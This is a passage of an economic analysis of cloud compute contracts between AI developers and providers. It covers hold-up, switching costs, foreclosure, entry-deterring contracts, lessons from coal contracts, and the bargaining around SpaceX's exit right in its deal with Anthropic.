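Neither side has to be a monopolist for this to happen. Many owners may have competed for the publisher's business, but after one of them has installed a press, the two can't easily replace each other. As Williamson argued in *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), his Nobel Prize lecture, specific assets turn a contest among many bidders into a bargain between a few, both during the contract and when it comes up for renewal. (A specific asset is one that loses value if its owner has to put it to another use.)

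An AI developer becomes dependent on its cloud provider gradually. Its engineers write software for a particular chip, and much of that software won't run on another company's chips. FTC staff noted that CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, worked only with Nvidia's chips and that Amazon's Neuron worked only with Amazon's. In January 2025 Amazon and Google offered their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips could not have changed clouds without also changing chips. Engineers also learn how to keep a provider's machines running well, and some of that knowledge is useless with another provider.

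OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure. A change to its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later, in December 2020. The change concerned one project, so it does not show how long most of the work took, but it suggests that OpenAI could not move quickly even when it was much smaller.

When the contract expires, the provider can charge more than a rival because the developer would have to pay to move. The most it can add per year is the cost of moving divided by the number of years in the new contract. Suppose a rival offers the same capacity for $1 billion a year, and moving would cost the developer $300 million in engineering work, duplicated capacity and delays. The provider could charge up to $1.1 billion a year for a three-year renewal, or $1.3 billion for a one-year renewal.

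Before renewal, the contract protects the developer from an outright price increase. The provider still decides how quickly to fix faults. It also decides who gets new chips first and how much to charge for extra capacity, unless the contract covers these points. A developer that needs more capacity than it reserved has to negotiate with a provider that knows how hard it would be for the developer to leave.

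FTC staff were also concerned about contractual switching costs, such as exclusivity clauses and spending commitments. They thought developers might accept longer commitments than they would otherwise choose when a provider offered compute and investment as a package. They could not tell whether a developer could have obtained the compute and investment without the other terms. A developer might also have to stay with a provider's cloud to receive its next investment.

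One cost of leaving a cloud provider, the egress fees it charges customers to move data out, has started to fall. The staff expected these fees to matter for the vast amounts of data used in AI. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) announced changes to its egress and switching terms for British Azure customers. EU law will abolish switching fees from 2027, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. Lower fees do little for a developer whose software runs on only one company's chips. To reduce that dependence, it would have to write software that works on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic has done. Williamson noted that a buyer who makes such design choices usually gives up some performance.

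A provider doesn't need equity to hold up a developer, and owning shares weakens the motive. Microsoft held 27 percent of OpenAI after October 2025. If it had charged OpenAI an extra $100 million, about $27 million of OpenAI's loss would have fallen on Microsoft as a shareholder, leaving it roughly $73 million better off before tax. A provider without shares would have kept the whole $100 million. Klein and colleagues proposed common ownership as a remedy for hold-up, and a minority stake provides part of that remedy. But an investor may also gain other leverage, as Amazon did over OpenAI until Amazon had paid for all its shares.

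### Favouring the provider's own models

Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a customer they need, or making it more expensive for them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all build AI models as well as renting out compute, so some of their best customers are also their competitors. Such a provider could foreclose a developer without refusing to supply it, by delivering late, quoting a high price for extra capacity or reserving the newest chips for its own researchers.

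A provider that withholds compute from a developer loses a paying customer. Suppose the provider earns $20 in profit from renting the compute, and the developer uses it to earn another $60 in profit from its own customers. If the provider withholds the compute, it loses the $20, and it comes out ahead only if enough of the developer's customers move to a model in which the provider has a financial interest. The table assumes that any model they move to would also earn $60 from them.

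| The provider's interests | Profit lost by withholding | Profit gained if every customer moves | Share of customers that must move for it to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model of its own and no shares | $20 | $0 | It never pays |
| Its own model, no shares in the developer | $20 | $60 | One-third |
| Its own model and 25% of the developer | $35 | $60 | 58% |
| No model of its own, 25% of a rival developer | $20 | $15 | It never pays |

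In these examples, a provider has the strongest motive to withhold compute when it competes with the developer and owns none of it. Owning a quarter of the developer weakens that motive by adding $15 to what the provider loses if it withholds compute. A provider that owns a quarter of a rival developer has some reason to favour that rival, but it receives only a quarter of the rival's gain.

Scarcity makes foreclosure cheaper, because a provider that can rent the same chips to someone else at the same price no longer loses the $20. A provider with its own model and no shares in the developer profits even if only a few customers switch to its model. If it owns 25 percent of the developer, a quarter of the customers have to switch before it profits. A stake in one of the developer's rivals also becomes enough of a motive on its own.

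Google supplies OpenAI without any announced stake in it, and has both kinds of motive to favour OpenAI's rivals, because it sells its own Gemini models and owns part of Anthropic. SpaceX has a motive to favour Grok over Claude and, from early 2027, can give Anthropic 90 days' notice to end their contract. Oracle, which was only a supplier to OpenAI as of 2025, has a weaker motive. Vipra and Korinek listed it in 2023 among the investors in Cohere, a smaller AI developer. A neocloud that builds no frontier models and owns no shares in AI developers has little reason to favour one customer over another unless one will pay more.

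Documents the FTC collected show that investing in a developer can also affect whether a provider becomes its competitor. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. At least one provider, however, saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would help it learn about frontier models until its own could compete, so an investment may only delay competition between the two companies.

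FTC staff wrote that a provider "might consider" limiting other developers' access to compute because of its stake in a partner. They described no case of a provider doing this to harm a rival. Evidence that a provider turned developers away would not be enough to show this motive, since a provider that had run out of chips would also have to turn some away.

The staff also raised the concern that if a partnership prevents a large developer from buying compute elsewhere, competing cloud companies may lose the customer they need to expand. Other developers would then have fewer providers to choose from.

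### Contracts that keep new providers out

Long commitments can have this effect even without an exclusivity clause. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published the standard model of this effect in 1987, and an earlier version appears in Bolton (1986), *The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory*. They were responding to the legal scholars Richard Posner and Robert Bork, who doubted that customers would help a monopolist exclude competitors unless it compensated them. Aghion and Bolton showed that a new competitor can end up paying that compensation.

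In an example that fits Bolton's equations, a developer would pay up to $150 for a unit of compute that costs its current provider $50 to supply. A new provider may enter next year, and its cost per unit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If the developer signs no contract, the new provider enters whenever its cost is below $50, which happens half the time, and competition lowers the price to $50. Otherwise the current provider charges $150. The developer therefore pays $100 on average.

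Now the present provider offers a fixed price of $100, with a $75 penalty if the developer leaves. The developer expects to pay the same as before, so it has no reason to refuse. But a newcomer must now charge $25 or less, because the developer would also pay the penalty. The chance of entry falls from one half to one quarter. A newcomer with costs of $40 stays out, even though it could supply the compute more cheaply than the present provider. The provider's expected profit rises from $50 to $56.25, because it collects the penalty whenever a very efficient newcomer enters.

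Bolton concluded that the best contract for the incumbent makes entry by a competitor less likely but never rules it out. Many compute contracts deter entry more strongly. Under take-or-pay, a developer that leaves early still owes the full minimum payment, so the penalty for leaving equals the contract price. A new provider would have to offer its compute for free to replace capacity that the developer must pay for anyway.

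In Bolton's model, though, an incumbent gains nothing from shutting out newcomers completely, because then no one pays the penalty. Providers that insist on take-or-pay probably have another purpose, such as making sure they recover the cost of a data centre. The commitment still prevents a newcomer from winning that part of the developer's spending.

Bolton also distinguished a contract's nominal length from how long it binds the parties. If either party could leave at any time for free, a contract of any length would have no effect on entry. By that measure, a newcomer could compete for most of SpaceX's business with Anthropic once Anthropic can give notice, but it would find it much harder to win the business covered by Anthropic's minimum payments to Google.

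Later economists found that the result depends on two assumptions:

- **The parties don't renegotiate.** If they can, the developer and its provider have a reason to reduce the penalty when a cheaper newcomer appears, and to share the savings. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, showed that renegotiation alone overturns Aghion and Bolton's conclusion. The conclusion returns, however, if the model also includes investment in the relationship. Compute contracts involve enormous investments by providers, so renegotiation may not be enough to keep the market open.
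- **Entry itself is not too expensive.** In Moen and Riis, *Efficient Exclusion*, newcomers have to spend money to enter and need to earn it back. A large penalty may stop them from entering at all, in which case nobody pays it, so the developer and its provider have less reason to include one. The cost of building a data centre makes this objection relevant to compute.

A provider can also exclude newcomers by signing exclusive contracts with so many customers that too few remain to support a competitor. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) considers a market with 100 customers in which a new supplier needs at least 15 to survive. An incumbent that signs exclusive contracts with 86 leaves only 14. Each customer signs because it expects the others to sign, which would leave no competitor to wait for. In the market for frontier compute, a few developers sign the largest contracts,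 so exclusive deals with two or three of them might be enough to keep out a new provider.

Smaller customers can face the same problem when leaving is expensive. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017) found that an incumbent can use break-up fees to keep out a more efficient competitor when no single customer's choice affects whether that competitor enters. That condition fits an ordinary business renting cloud services better than it fits OpenAI, whose business could justify building an entire data centre.

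British evidence suggests that many ordinary customers stay with their cloud provider. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch providers, and it listed committed spending and volume discounts among the commercial barriers to switching. Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* reported that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, had earlier warned that discounts for committed spending encourage customers to rely on a single provider. Switching may be low partly because customers are satisfied. These customers also have far less bargaining power than a frontier developer, which can ask several cloud providers to compete for an order worth billions.

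None of these theories requires the provider to own shares in the developer. A provider that invests may find it easier to obtain a long commitment because it can offer cash in return, but a provider without equity could offer a discount instead. The theories apply less well to developers whose needs grow quickly. In Aghion and Bolton's model, the customer buys only one unit, which the contract covers. A developer that needs twice as much compute next year can sign a large contract with a new provider while still owing the old one everything it promised.

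### What a provider learns about its customers

A provider has to know how much compute a developer wants, where and when. A large order for training chips therefore gives it some idea of when the developer plans to train its next model. If the provider also trains models, it could use that information to time its own releases.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft learn more through their model catalogues, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where businesses can choose among models from many developers. FTC staff reported that a cloud company can see which models its customers use and how much they use them. From this it can learn what size of model businesses prefer, how quickly they need responses and what they will pay. At least one provider compared usage of its own models with usage of other companies' models and drew on the results in business decisions.

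A provider can get this information without owning shares in a developer or renting it training compute, because the developer reveals it by selling models through the provider's catalogue. Microsoft listed nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue in 2024, far more than it could have obtained through partnerships like the one with OpenAI. The FTC staff left open how providers respond to this information. A cloud company might build its own version of a popular type of model, or decide that the existing ones are too good to compete with.

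Partnerships gave some providers knowledge of their partners' development methods and suggestions on chip design, in addition to the revenue data and embedded employees that the staff described. One provider wrote that working with its partner would let it learn the "art" of refining models more quickly than waiting for its own models to mature. One respondent described the risk of a provider "cloning" its partner's research, and one provider noted that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat. These exchanges don't require equity either, but a developer has less reason to allow them in an ordinary purchase of compute.

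Information can also make hold-up more effective. In Klein and colleagues' example, the press owner asks for more after noticing that the publisher's profits have risen. A compute provider that sees a developer's usage climb knows that the developer has more to lose from an interruption and can perhaps pay more to avoid one. This information would also be useful to a neocloud with no models of its own to improve.

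A developer can ask for a contract that keeps usage data away from the provider's model-building teams, but it may struggle to check whether the provider complies. FTC staff said the importance of these information advantages needed further study, including a comparison with what cloud companies learn about developers they don't partner with.

### The objection from two FTC commissioners

Two FTC commissioners dissented from Section 5 of the staff report, which covered the partnerships' possible consequences, including switching costs, access to compute and sensitive information. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the facts that the staff had gathered about the partnerships, but advised readers to skip Section 5 or to read it "with tremendous skepticism".

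Ferguson pointed out that the study had taken less than a year and covered three partnerships between five companies. He thought it was too narrow to support broad conclusions about the future of the industry, or even about the three partnerships. The staff had acknowledged that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the scope of their report, and Ferguson thought the Commission should not have published speculation instead.

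His objection is strong against claims about how often providers use their leverage or how much harm they cause, because the staff would have needed evidence from other cloud companies and from developers outside the partnerships to support them. It is weaker against the claim that providers could use their leverage. Software that runs on only one company's chips is expensive to move regardless of how many partnerships the FTC studied, and the theories of hold-up and entry deterrence do not rest on the staff's documents.

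Ferguson wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant, and that the FTC had to make sure those companies did not blunt that challenge by controlling AI innovators. He also warned that heavy regulation could stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, likewise accepted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She suggested future research could examine whether contracts between cloud companies and developers include conditions or design requirements that restrict what consumers can say or see. A provider would not need shares to impose such a condition on a developer that could not do without its compute.

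## The case that supply contracts spread control

The companies that sign compute contracts tend to describe them as ordinary purchases that give a developer more places to run its models. When OpenAI announced its AWS contract in November 2025, the deal covered only supply and included no equity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "strengthens the broad compute ecosystem". Until a few weeks earlier, Microsoft had the right to bid for OpenAI's new capacity before anyone else. On this view, contracts like the one with AWS reduce a single powerful investor's control over a developer, because several sellers now compete for the developer's orders.

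### Independence without shares

A supplier without shares has no vote on the developer's decisions, no claim to a board seat as an owner, and no right to use the models unless it obtains a licence. When the contract ends, the provider keeps its buildings, but the models stay with the developer. Investment may lead to much more control. The deals that FTC staff studied, which combined investment with cloud contracts, left open the possibility that the cloud companies would one day acquire the developers outright.

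OpenAI's purchases in 2025 fit this argument well. By the end of that year, four companies with no announced stake in OpenAI had agreed to supply it with compute, so Microsoft, a shareholder, was no longer its only potential large supplier.

The argument is weaker where investors have accepted shares without control, as Anthropic's strategic partners have. Anthropic says their non-voting shares generally gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but those votes then belong to the buyer. Google therefore has hardly more say at Anthropic's shareholder meetings than Lambda, which owns no shares in it under the reported terms. Either company would have to get its influence over Anthropic mainly from its contracts.

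### Growing without selling the company

A one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion to build, including about $35 billion for chips, according to industry estimates in Maginative's *Anthropic Secures 1M Google TPUs While Keeping Amazon as Primary Training Partner*. At that price, Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI up to October 2024, $13.75 billion, would have paid for just over a quarter of a gigawatt.

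Even a record share sale raised too little for Anthropic to build as much computing capacity as it can get through Amazon. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026 at a value near $1.5 trillion, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience. That would pay for about 1.6 gigawatts, while Anthropic's hybrid arrangement with Amazon alone covers up to five.

Renting is also faster than building. Anthropic's May 2026 contract with SpaceX, provisionally classed as a pure supply deal, gave it exclusive use of a site that SpaceX had already built, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

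Economists see another drawback to owning everything. Paul Joskow argued in *Vertical Integration* (2003) that a company that makes its own inputs loses touch with what outside suppliers charge and what new technology they offer. Its internal division may even hide a better outside offer to protect itself. Joskow saw a similar danger in a very long-term contract that covers everything a buyer needs, so his argument favours buying from several providers over signing one large deal.

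A developer that rents compute still has to raise money. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon combined more than $100 billion of cloud spending with an Amazon investment of $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more tied to commercial milestones. A developer with such a large bill needs many customers or a lot of outside capital, and its provider may be the investor with the most available cash. Amazon invested in OpenAI within months of becoming its supplier.

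### The developer's leverage over the provider

Hold-up can also hurt the provider, just as the publisher could use it against the owner of the printing press. Once a provider has built a gigawatt-scale data centre, it can't move the building or the grid connection, and few companies could use all the site's capacity.

Recent deals by Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 million per megawatt per year, according to 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm. At that rate, a gigawatt would bring the provider $16 billion a year. If the next-best customer would pay only $11 billion, the developer could threaten to leave unless the provider cut its price to slightly above that, and the provider could lose almost $5 billion a year.

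This threat only works in a weak market, because when chips are scarce, another customer will pay the full $16 billion. The provider is also safer if it has bought standard Nvidia chips, because it can divide the site among many smaller customers. A site full of chips that only one developer knows how to use well would be much harder to rent out.

Joskow noted that a contract may require both sides to make investments that would be worth less outside the deal, since each side then has something to lose by behaving badly. Amazon and Anthropic have ended up in roughly this position. Project Rainier, the computing cluster they work on together, contains hundreds of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic has adapted its software to run on them.

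But mutual dependence doesn't guarantee cooperation. Joskow thought that bargaining between two companies that can't replace each other would generally be inefficient, partly because neither knows what the other would accept. They may spend a lot of time and money haggling, and may delay useful investments in the meantime.

### Why a long contract can prevent hold-up

A provider has more reason to invest in a better design if the companies agree the price before anyone builds. Suppose the provider could spend $3 billion on a design that would save it $5 billion in running costs. If the companies set the price only after construction, the developer might bargain for half of the saving. The provider would then keep only $2.5 billion, less than it had spent, so it wouldn't choose the better design, even though the two companies together would have gained $2 billion. If they fix the price first,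 the provider keeps the whole saving and makes the investment.

In Joskow's notation, the supplier earns P − C(I) − I, where P is the price, I is the investment and C(I) is the running cost after that investment. Because P is fixed in advance, the supplier earns the most by choosing the investment that minimizes its total cost, C(I) + I.

Take-or-pay contracts can help a market grow, even though they can also keep newcomers out. A provider that knows a customer will pay for several years can borrow and build, and the customer knows that the provider can't double the price once the customer's software depends on the provider's chips.

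No contract covers everything, and enforcing one in court is slow and expensive. A detailed contract can also become a burden when conditions change. Joskow gave the example of General Motors and Fisher Body, which made GM's car bodies. Their long-term contract worked for a while, but it didn't account for a big increase in demand, and the companies came into conflict over where to locate plants. AI developers are signing contracts of up to ten years while their demand for compute is growing much faster than the demand for cars did.

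The protection also ends when the contract does. Evidence from American cable television, where cities awarded long franchises to private operators, is somewhat reassuring. Mark Zupan found that only 7 of 3,516 communities had failed to renew with their existing operator (reported in Crocker and Masten's 1996 review of research on long-term contracts). But when he compared 59 renewals with 66 new franchises, only two of the six terms he examined differed significantly, so operators had apparently not used their position to demand much more.

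Low switching rates, like those the CMA found among British cloud customers, are weak evidence of exploitation on their own. Zupan attributed cable operators' restraint to their concern for their reputation, penalty clauses, the cities' bargaining power and the possibility that cities would run the service themselves. Anthropic can make a similar threat, since it plans to set up its own data centres. Crocker and Masten were more cautious about the cable research, because it did not compare franchises with regulation, and more than a fifth of communities in a related survey reported major disputes, delays, poor service or other problems.

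### Joskow's study of coal contracts

Joskow had earlier tested whether companies really use long contracts to avoid hold-up. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts between American coal mines and electric utilities, all in force in 1979. He expected longer contracts where a power plant and a mine depended more on each other, and he measured that dependence in three ways. Crocker and Masten give the results:

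| Source of dependence | Joskow's measure | Effect on contract length |
|---|---|---|
| A plant designed for a particular coal, with few other ways to get it | Whether the coal came from the West or the East | 11 years longer in the West |
| A plant built next to the mine | Whether the plant was at the "mine mouth" | 12 years longer |
| Capacity that would be hard to sell or replace | The quantity of coal in the contract | 13 years longer for each extra million tons |

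The regional comparison works because eastern utilities could choose among many small mines that produced fairly uniform coal and had several ways to transport it. Western mines were large and far apart, and their coal varied more in quality. A western utility often had to design its boilers for the coal from one mine.

These results fit the theory closely, but they don't prove that dependence caused the longer contracts. A utility chooses its boiler, location and contract together, so something else could affect all three. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this by studying a 1990 change in US pollution law, and found wide support for the theory. Kozhevnikova and Lange, in *Determinants of Contract Duration*, explained that many plants responded to that law by blending or switching coal, which made them less dependent on particular mines. Their results from 1,914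 contracts generally matched the theory, with shorter contracts where mines and plants had more alternatives. The average length of coal contracts fell from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, according to Kosnik and Lange (2009).

Buyers can have reasons besides fear of hold-up to sign long contracts. Jha's *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants* reports that coal-fired plants facing more uncertain spot prices between 1983 and 1997 signed longer contracts. They also bought from more counties and paid higher contract prices on average, apparently to insure themselves against price swings.

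Some utilities may also have had little reason to avoid expensive commitments. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *For Some, Coal Contracts are, "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose"*, merchant generators buy two-thirds of their coal on the spot market, while regulated utilities, whose customers bear the cost, are much more likely to sign long contracts. AI developers have no captive customers to pay for a bad contract, so their willingness to sign is somewhat better evidence that they expect to benefit.

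### How far coal resembles compute

A mine can supply much the same coal for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. OpenAI's November 2025 contract with AWS was for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. By September 2026, Lambda and Nscale were making deals for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin.

A compute provider can also recover its costs faster than the owner of a mine-mouth power plant. At $16 billion a year, its revenue would match the $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site in a little over three years, though it would also have to pay for power, staff and interest. It therefore needs a commitment of several years rather than several decades. The building and grid connection last longer than the chips but cost much less. 22V Research put the rent for a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no chips, at $2 million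 per megawatt per year, an eighth of the price with chips.

Even so, some compute contracts run for six to ten years, about as long as coal contracts did in the 1990s. Anthropic's ten-year hybrid arrangement with Amazon is for Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. These chips will almost certainly be obsolete before the contract ends in 2036. Unless the contract already specifies the replacement chips and their price, the two companies will have to negotiate again while Anthropic still depends on Amazon.

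Anthropic's contracts loosely fit Joskow's pattern. The longest is with Amazon, whose chips require the most specialised software. The shortest commitment is to SpaceX, whose Nvidia chips many other companies could use. But a handful of contracts can't establish much, and Amazon is also an investor, which may explain the longer term.

Uncertainty is another reason to expect shorter contracts for compute. Crocker and Masten found that uncertainty after the 1973 oil embargo shortened natural gas contracts by about three years. Coal buyers in Jha's study instead chose longer contracts, because those were safer for them. An AI developer faces both risks, since it could run short of chips if it commits to too little, or owe money for outdated ones if it commits to too much.

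### Running one model on different chips

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in making its suppliers interchangeable. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* described a strategy based on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic said in 2026 that it trains and runs Claude on all three, which lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes its service more resilient. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* said this approach gives Anthropic "competitive leverage".

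This is possible because an AI model is essentially a large set of numbers and a series of mathematical operations, mostly matrix multiplications, which all three kinds of chip can perform. Engineers can describe the operations once using tools such as PyTorch and JAX, and a compiler translates them for each chip. But the translated program may be slow, so engineers often have to rewrite its most heavily used parts to suit the chip's memory and the network between chips, then check that the model still gives equivalent answers. They may have to repeat much of this work for a new model design or a new generation of chips.

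A developer can divide the work of answering users among suppliers more easily than it can divide training. It can send one request to a TPU and the next to a GPU. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so a developer usually keeps each training run on one kind of chip. Anthropic called Amazon its primary training partner in 2026, even though it used Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

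The engineering cost matters much less to a large developer. Suppose that supporting another kind of chip takes 500 engineers at $1 million each per year, or $500 million in total. Anthropic owes about $70 billion, mostly for compute, in the year after September 2026, so the work would pay for itself if it lowered the bill by about 0.7 percent. A developer that spends $100 million a year on compute couldn't afford a team of that size. Even 50 engineers would cost as much as half its compute budget. Multi-sourcing of this kind therefore gives more independence to the few developers that already have the most bargaining power.

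Software that runs anywhere also helps little if no one has chips to spare. If a developer divides its work equally among three providers and one withdraws, the other two must each supply 50 percent more. Anthropic appears to have had little spare capacity in late 2026. A November survey that Patience cited found that, in the previous 30 days, usage limits had slowed or blocked work at 62 percent of companies using Claude, 37 percent of those using ChatGPT and 32 percent of those using Gemini.

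In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes said Anthropic had "more room for error" than a smaller AI lab because it had spread its compute across several providers, but distinguished its contracted capacity from the capacity already running. For now, using several providers probably helps Anthropic more with new orders, which it can give to whichever provider offers the best terms, than it would if a provider suddenly withdrew.

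### When the suppliers are also rivals

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to its main cloud suppliers. At least $389.9 billion of this, or 82 percent, was committed to its rivals Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Kahn. The first three are also investors in Anthropic, so its use of several suppliers is weak evidence on whether supply contracts without equity spread control.

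These companies also compete with one another to sell compute. If Google treated Anthropic badly, Amazon could win Anthropic's next order, and Google would lose revenue without necessarily gaining any customers for Gemini. This gives each provider a reason to treat Anthropic well as long as the others have capacity. Anthropic has less protection if all four keep more of their newest chips for their own models. Each would have its own reason to do this, even without coordination. Patience likewise thought that using several suppliers protected Anthropic but gave the hyperscalers "considerable say over its costs".

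Anthropic's range of chips may also narrow. 22V Research expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing fleet to peak in 2027, and the share supplied by Broadcom to exceed 70 percent by the end of the decade. Broadcom designs TPUs with Google, so Anthropic could rent from many data centres and still depend on those two companies for most of its chips. Setting up its own data centres would reduce Anthropic's dependence on cloud providers but not its dependence on Broadcom and Google for chips.

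Neoclouds such as Lambda and Nscale have no frontier models to favour, so they best fit the case for pure supply, but they are also among the suppliers least certain to deliver. Borrowing was already expensive for CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, whose unsecured bonds yielded around 15 percent in November 2026, according to Patience. Nvidia said that month that its support for such companies would be "disciplined and selective", with commitments that apply only once a neocloud has its own financing and working capacity.

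## Which side can afford to end the contract

Critics of the cloud providers expect a developer to lose more than its provider if their contract ends, while defenders of supply contracts point out that the provider would be left with a half-empty data centre. Either can be right, depending on what another tenant would pay the provider and what the developer would pay elsewhere. Both prices moved sharply in the second half of 2026.

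### A small model of the bargain

Suppose a provider and a developer are negotiating the monthly price of a block of compute. If the talks fail, the provider can rent the block to its next-best customer for $70 million a month, so it won't accept less. The developer can rent similar compute elsewhere for $110 million. Moving would cost it the equivalent of another $60 million a month in engineering work and lost output, so it won't pay its current provider more than $170 million.

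Any price between $70 million and $170 million leaves both companies better off than ending the contract would. Splitting the gain evenly gives a price of $120 million. The provider would get more than that if it could hold out longer than the developer, and less if it had interest to pay and couldn't wait.

If *v* is the rent the next tenant would pay, *a* the developer's next-best price and *s* its switching cost, the price must lie between *v* and *a* + *s*. If the two sides split the difference evenly, the price is (*v* + *a* + *s*) / 2. With no switching cost, the price in this example would be $90 million a month, so the switching cost adds $30 million a month to what the developer pays.

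When there is a glut of compute, all three numbers fall. The switching cost also falls, because the developer can start using a new site before leaving the old one and doesn't have to turn users away during the move.

| Millions of dollars a month | Tight market | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Next tenant would pay | 70 | 40 |
| Developer's next-best price | 110 | 60 |
| Developer's switching cost | 60 | 20 |
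| Possible prices | 70 to 170 | 40 to 80 |
| Even split | 120 | 60 |

A firm contract postpones this bargain until the term ends, but a company that can leave on short notice can reopen it at any time. Suppose the two companies have agreed on $100 million a month and either can give notice. In the glut, the developer should give notice, because it would then pay $60 million if the two sides agreed on an even split and $80 million, including the cost of moving, if they reached no deal.

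The provider takes a bigger risk when it gives notice in the tight market. It might raise the price to $120 million, but if the developer left, it would get only $70 million from the next tenant. With $20 million to gain and $30 million to lose, it should give notice only if it thinks the chance that the developer will accept the higher price is above 60 percent. Giving notice is safe only when the next tenant would pay more than the current one.

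### The argument over SpaceX's exit right

From early 2027, either company can give 90 days' notice to end SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic, which are provisionally classed as pure supply. On 8 November 2026 the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that this gave SpaceX enormous power. He said that if compute became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He called this "the kingmaking move", according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

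Palihapitiya expected newly elected Democratic governors to withdraw tax breaks for data centres and slow construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned for a pause in approving new ones. Fewer new sites would raise the rent on sites already running, so a replacement tenant would offer more, and Anthropic would pay more for its best alternative. But SpaceX is still building too, and Deutsche Bank analysts had warned that its capacity in Texas could be late.

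Elon Musk replied the same day that the exit right could help or hurt either company. If compute became plentiful and cheap, he said, SpaceX's revenue would fall, and neither company should complain about losing the bet. 凤凰网 added that Anthropic could renegotiate or leave if Amazon, Google and Microsoft delivered its capacity sooner than expected.

Market prices in the autumn of 2026 were too low for SpaceX to replace Anthropic with a customer paying two or three times as much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed reports that SpaceX had been asking smaller customers for $15 to $15.50 an hour for each Nvidia Blackwell chip, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google were paying about $10 to $12. Even the customers with the least bargaining power were therefore being asked to pay only roughly 25 to 55 percent more than Anthropic.

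SpaceX might not need another tenant at that price if Anthropic had nowhere else to go. The most SpaceX could charge would then depend on what the compute was worth to Anthropic, which spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. If SpaceX's capacity cost Anthropic the average amount and brought in the average revenue, doubling its price would raise that spending to $1.16 per dollar, and Anthropic would lose money on what it sold from those chips. Anthropic might accept the loss for a few months to keep its customers, or raise its own prices if its competitors were short of compute too, but it could hardly keep this up until 2029.

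SpaceX will probably be in its strongest position when it can first give notice. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that this is about nine months before Anthropic expects to start paying for nearly all of its conditional capacity, which still depends on matters such as other companies' financing and permits. Anthropic's listed payments for its firmer long-term commitments rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, so it should have more alternatives each quarter. Cape Fear Advisors assumed that Anthropic would drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, since it plans to replace its short-term compute.

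Musk wrote in May that SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very tight, but promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Earlier that month he had said that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release about the deal didn't mention such a right. That right would matter mainly if SpaceX wanted to cut Anthropic off at once, because from early 2027 SpaceX can end the contract with 90 days' notice without giving a reason.

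### What SpaceX would lose

In June 2026 SpaceX had to explain to the US securities regulator why it had not published its Anthropic agreements. It replied that its business did not depend substantially on them. If they ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models, as Cape Fear Advisors reported. SpaceX also cited the 90-day exit as evidence that it was not dependent. This is an odd argument, because a customer's freedom to leave makes its supplier's income less secure, and SpaceX's only protection is the ease of finding another customer.

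The customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5 percent in the third. According to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元*, SpaceX's next-largest customer, possibly several government agencies counted together, provided 16.6 percent, about half of that third-quarter share.

Google also rents compute from SpaceX, and the disclosed terms cover only supply. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays $920 million a month and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. SpaceX has agreed a similar exit clause with Reflection AI, a smaller developer. If Google does want more compute, as Musk said, it could take over some of Anthropic's capacity, so SpaceX could be firmer with Anthropic. But a glut of compute would give all three customers a reason to leave at the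 same time, when SpaceX would find it hardest to replace them.

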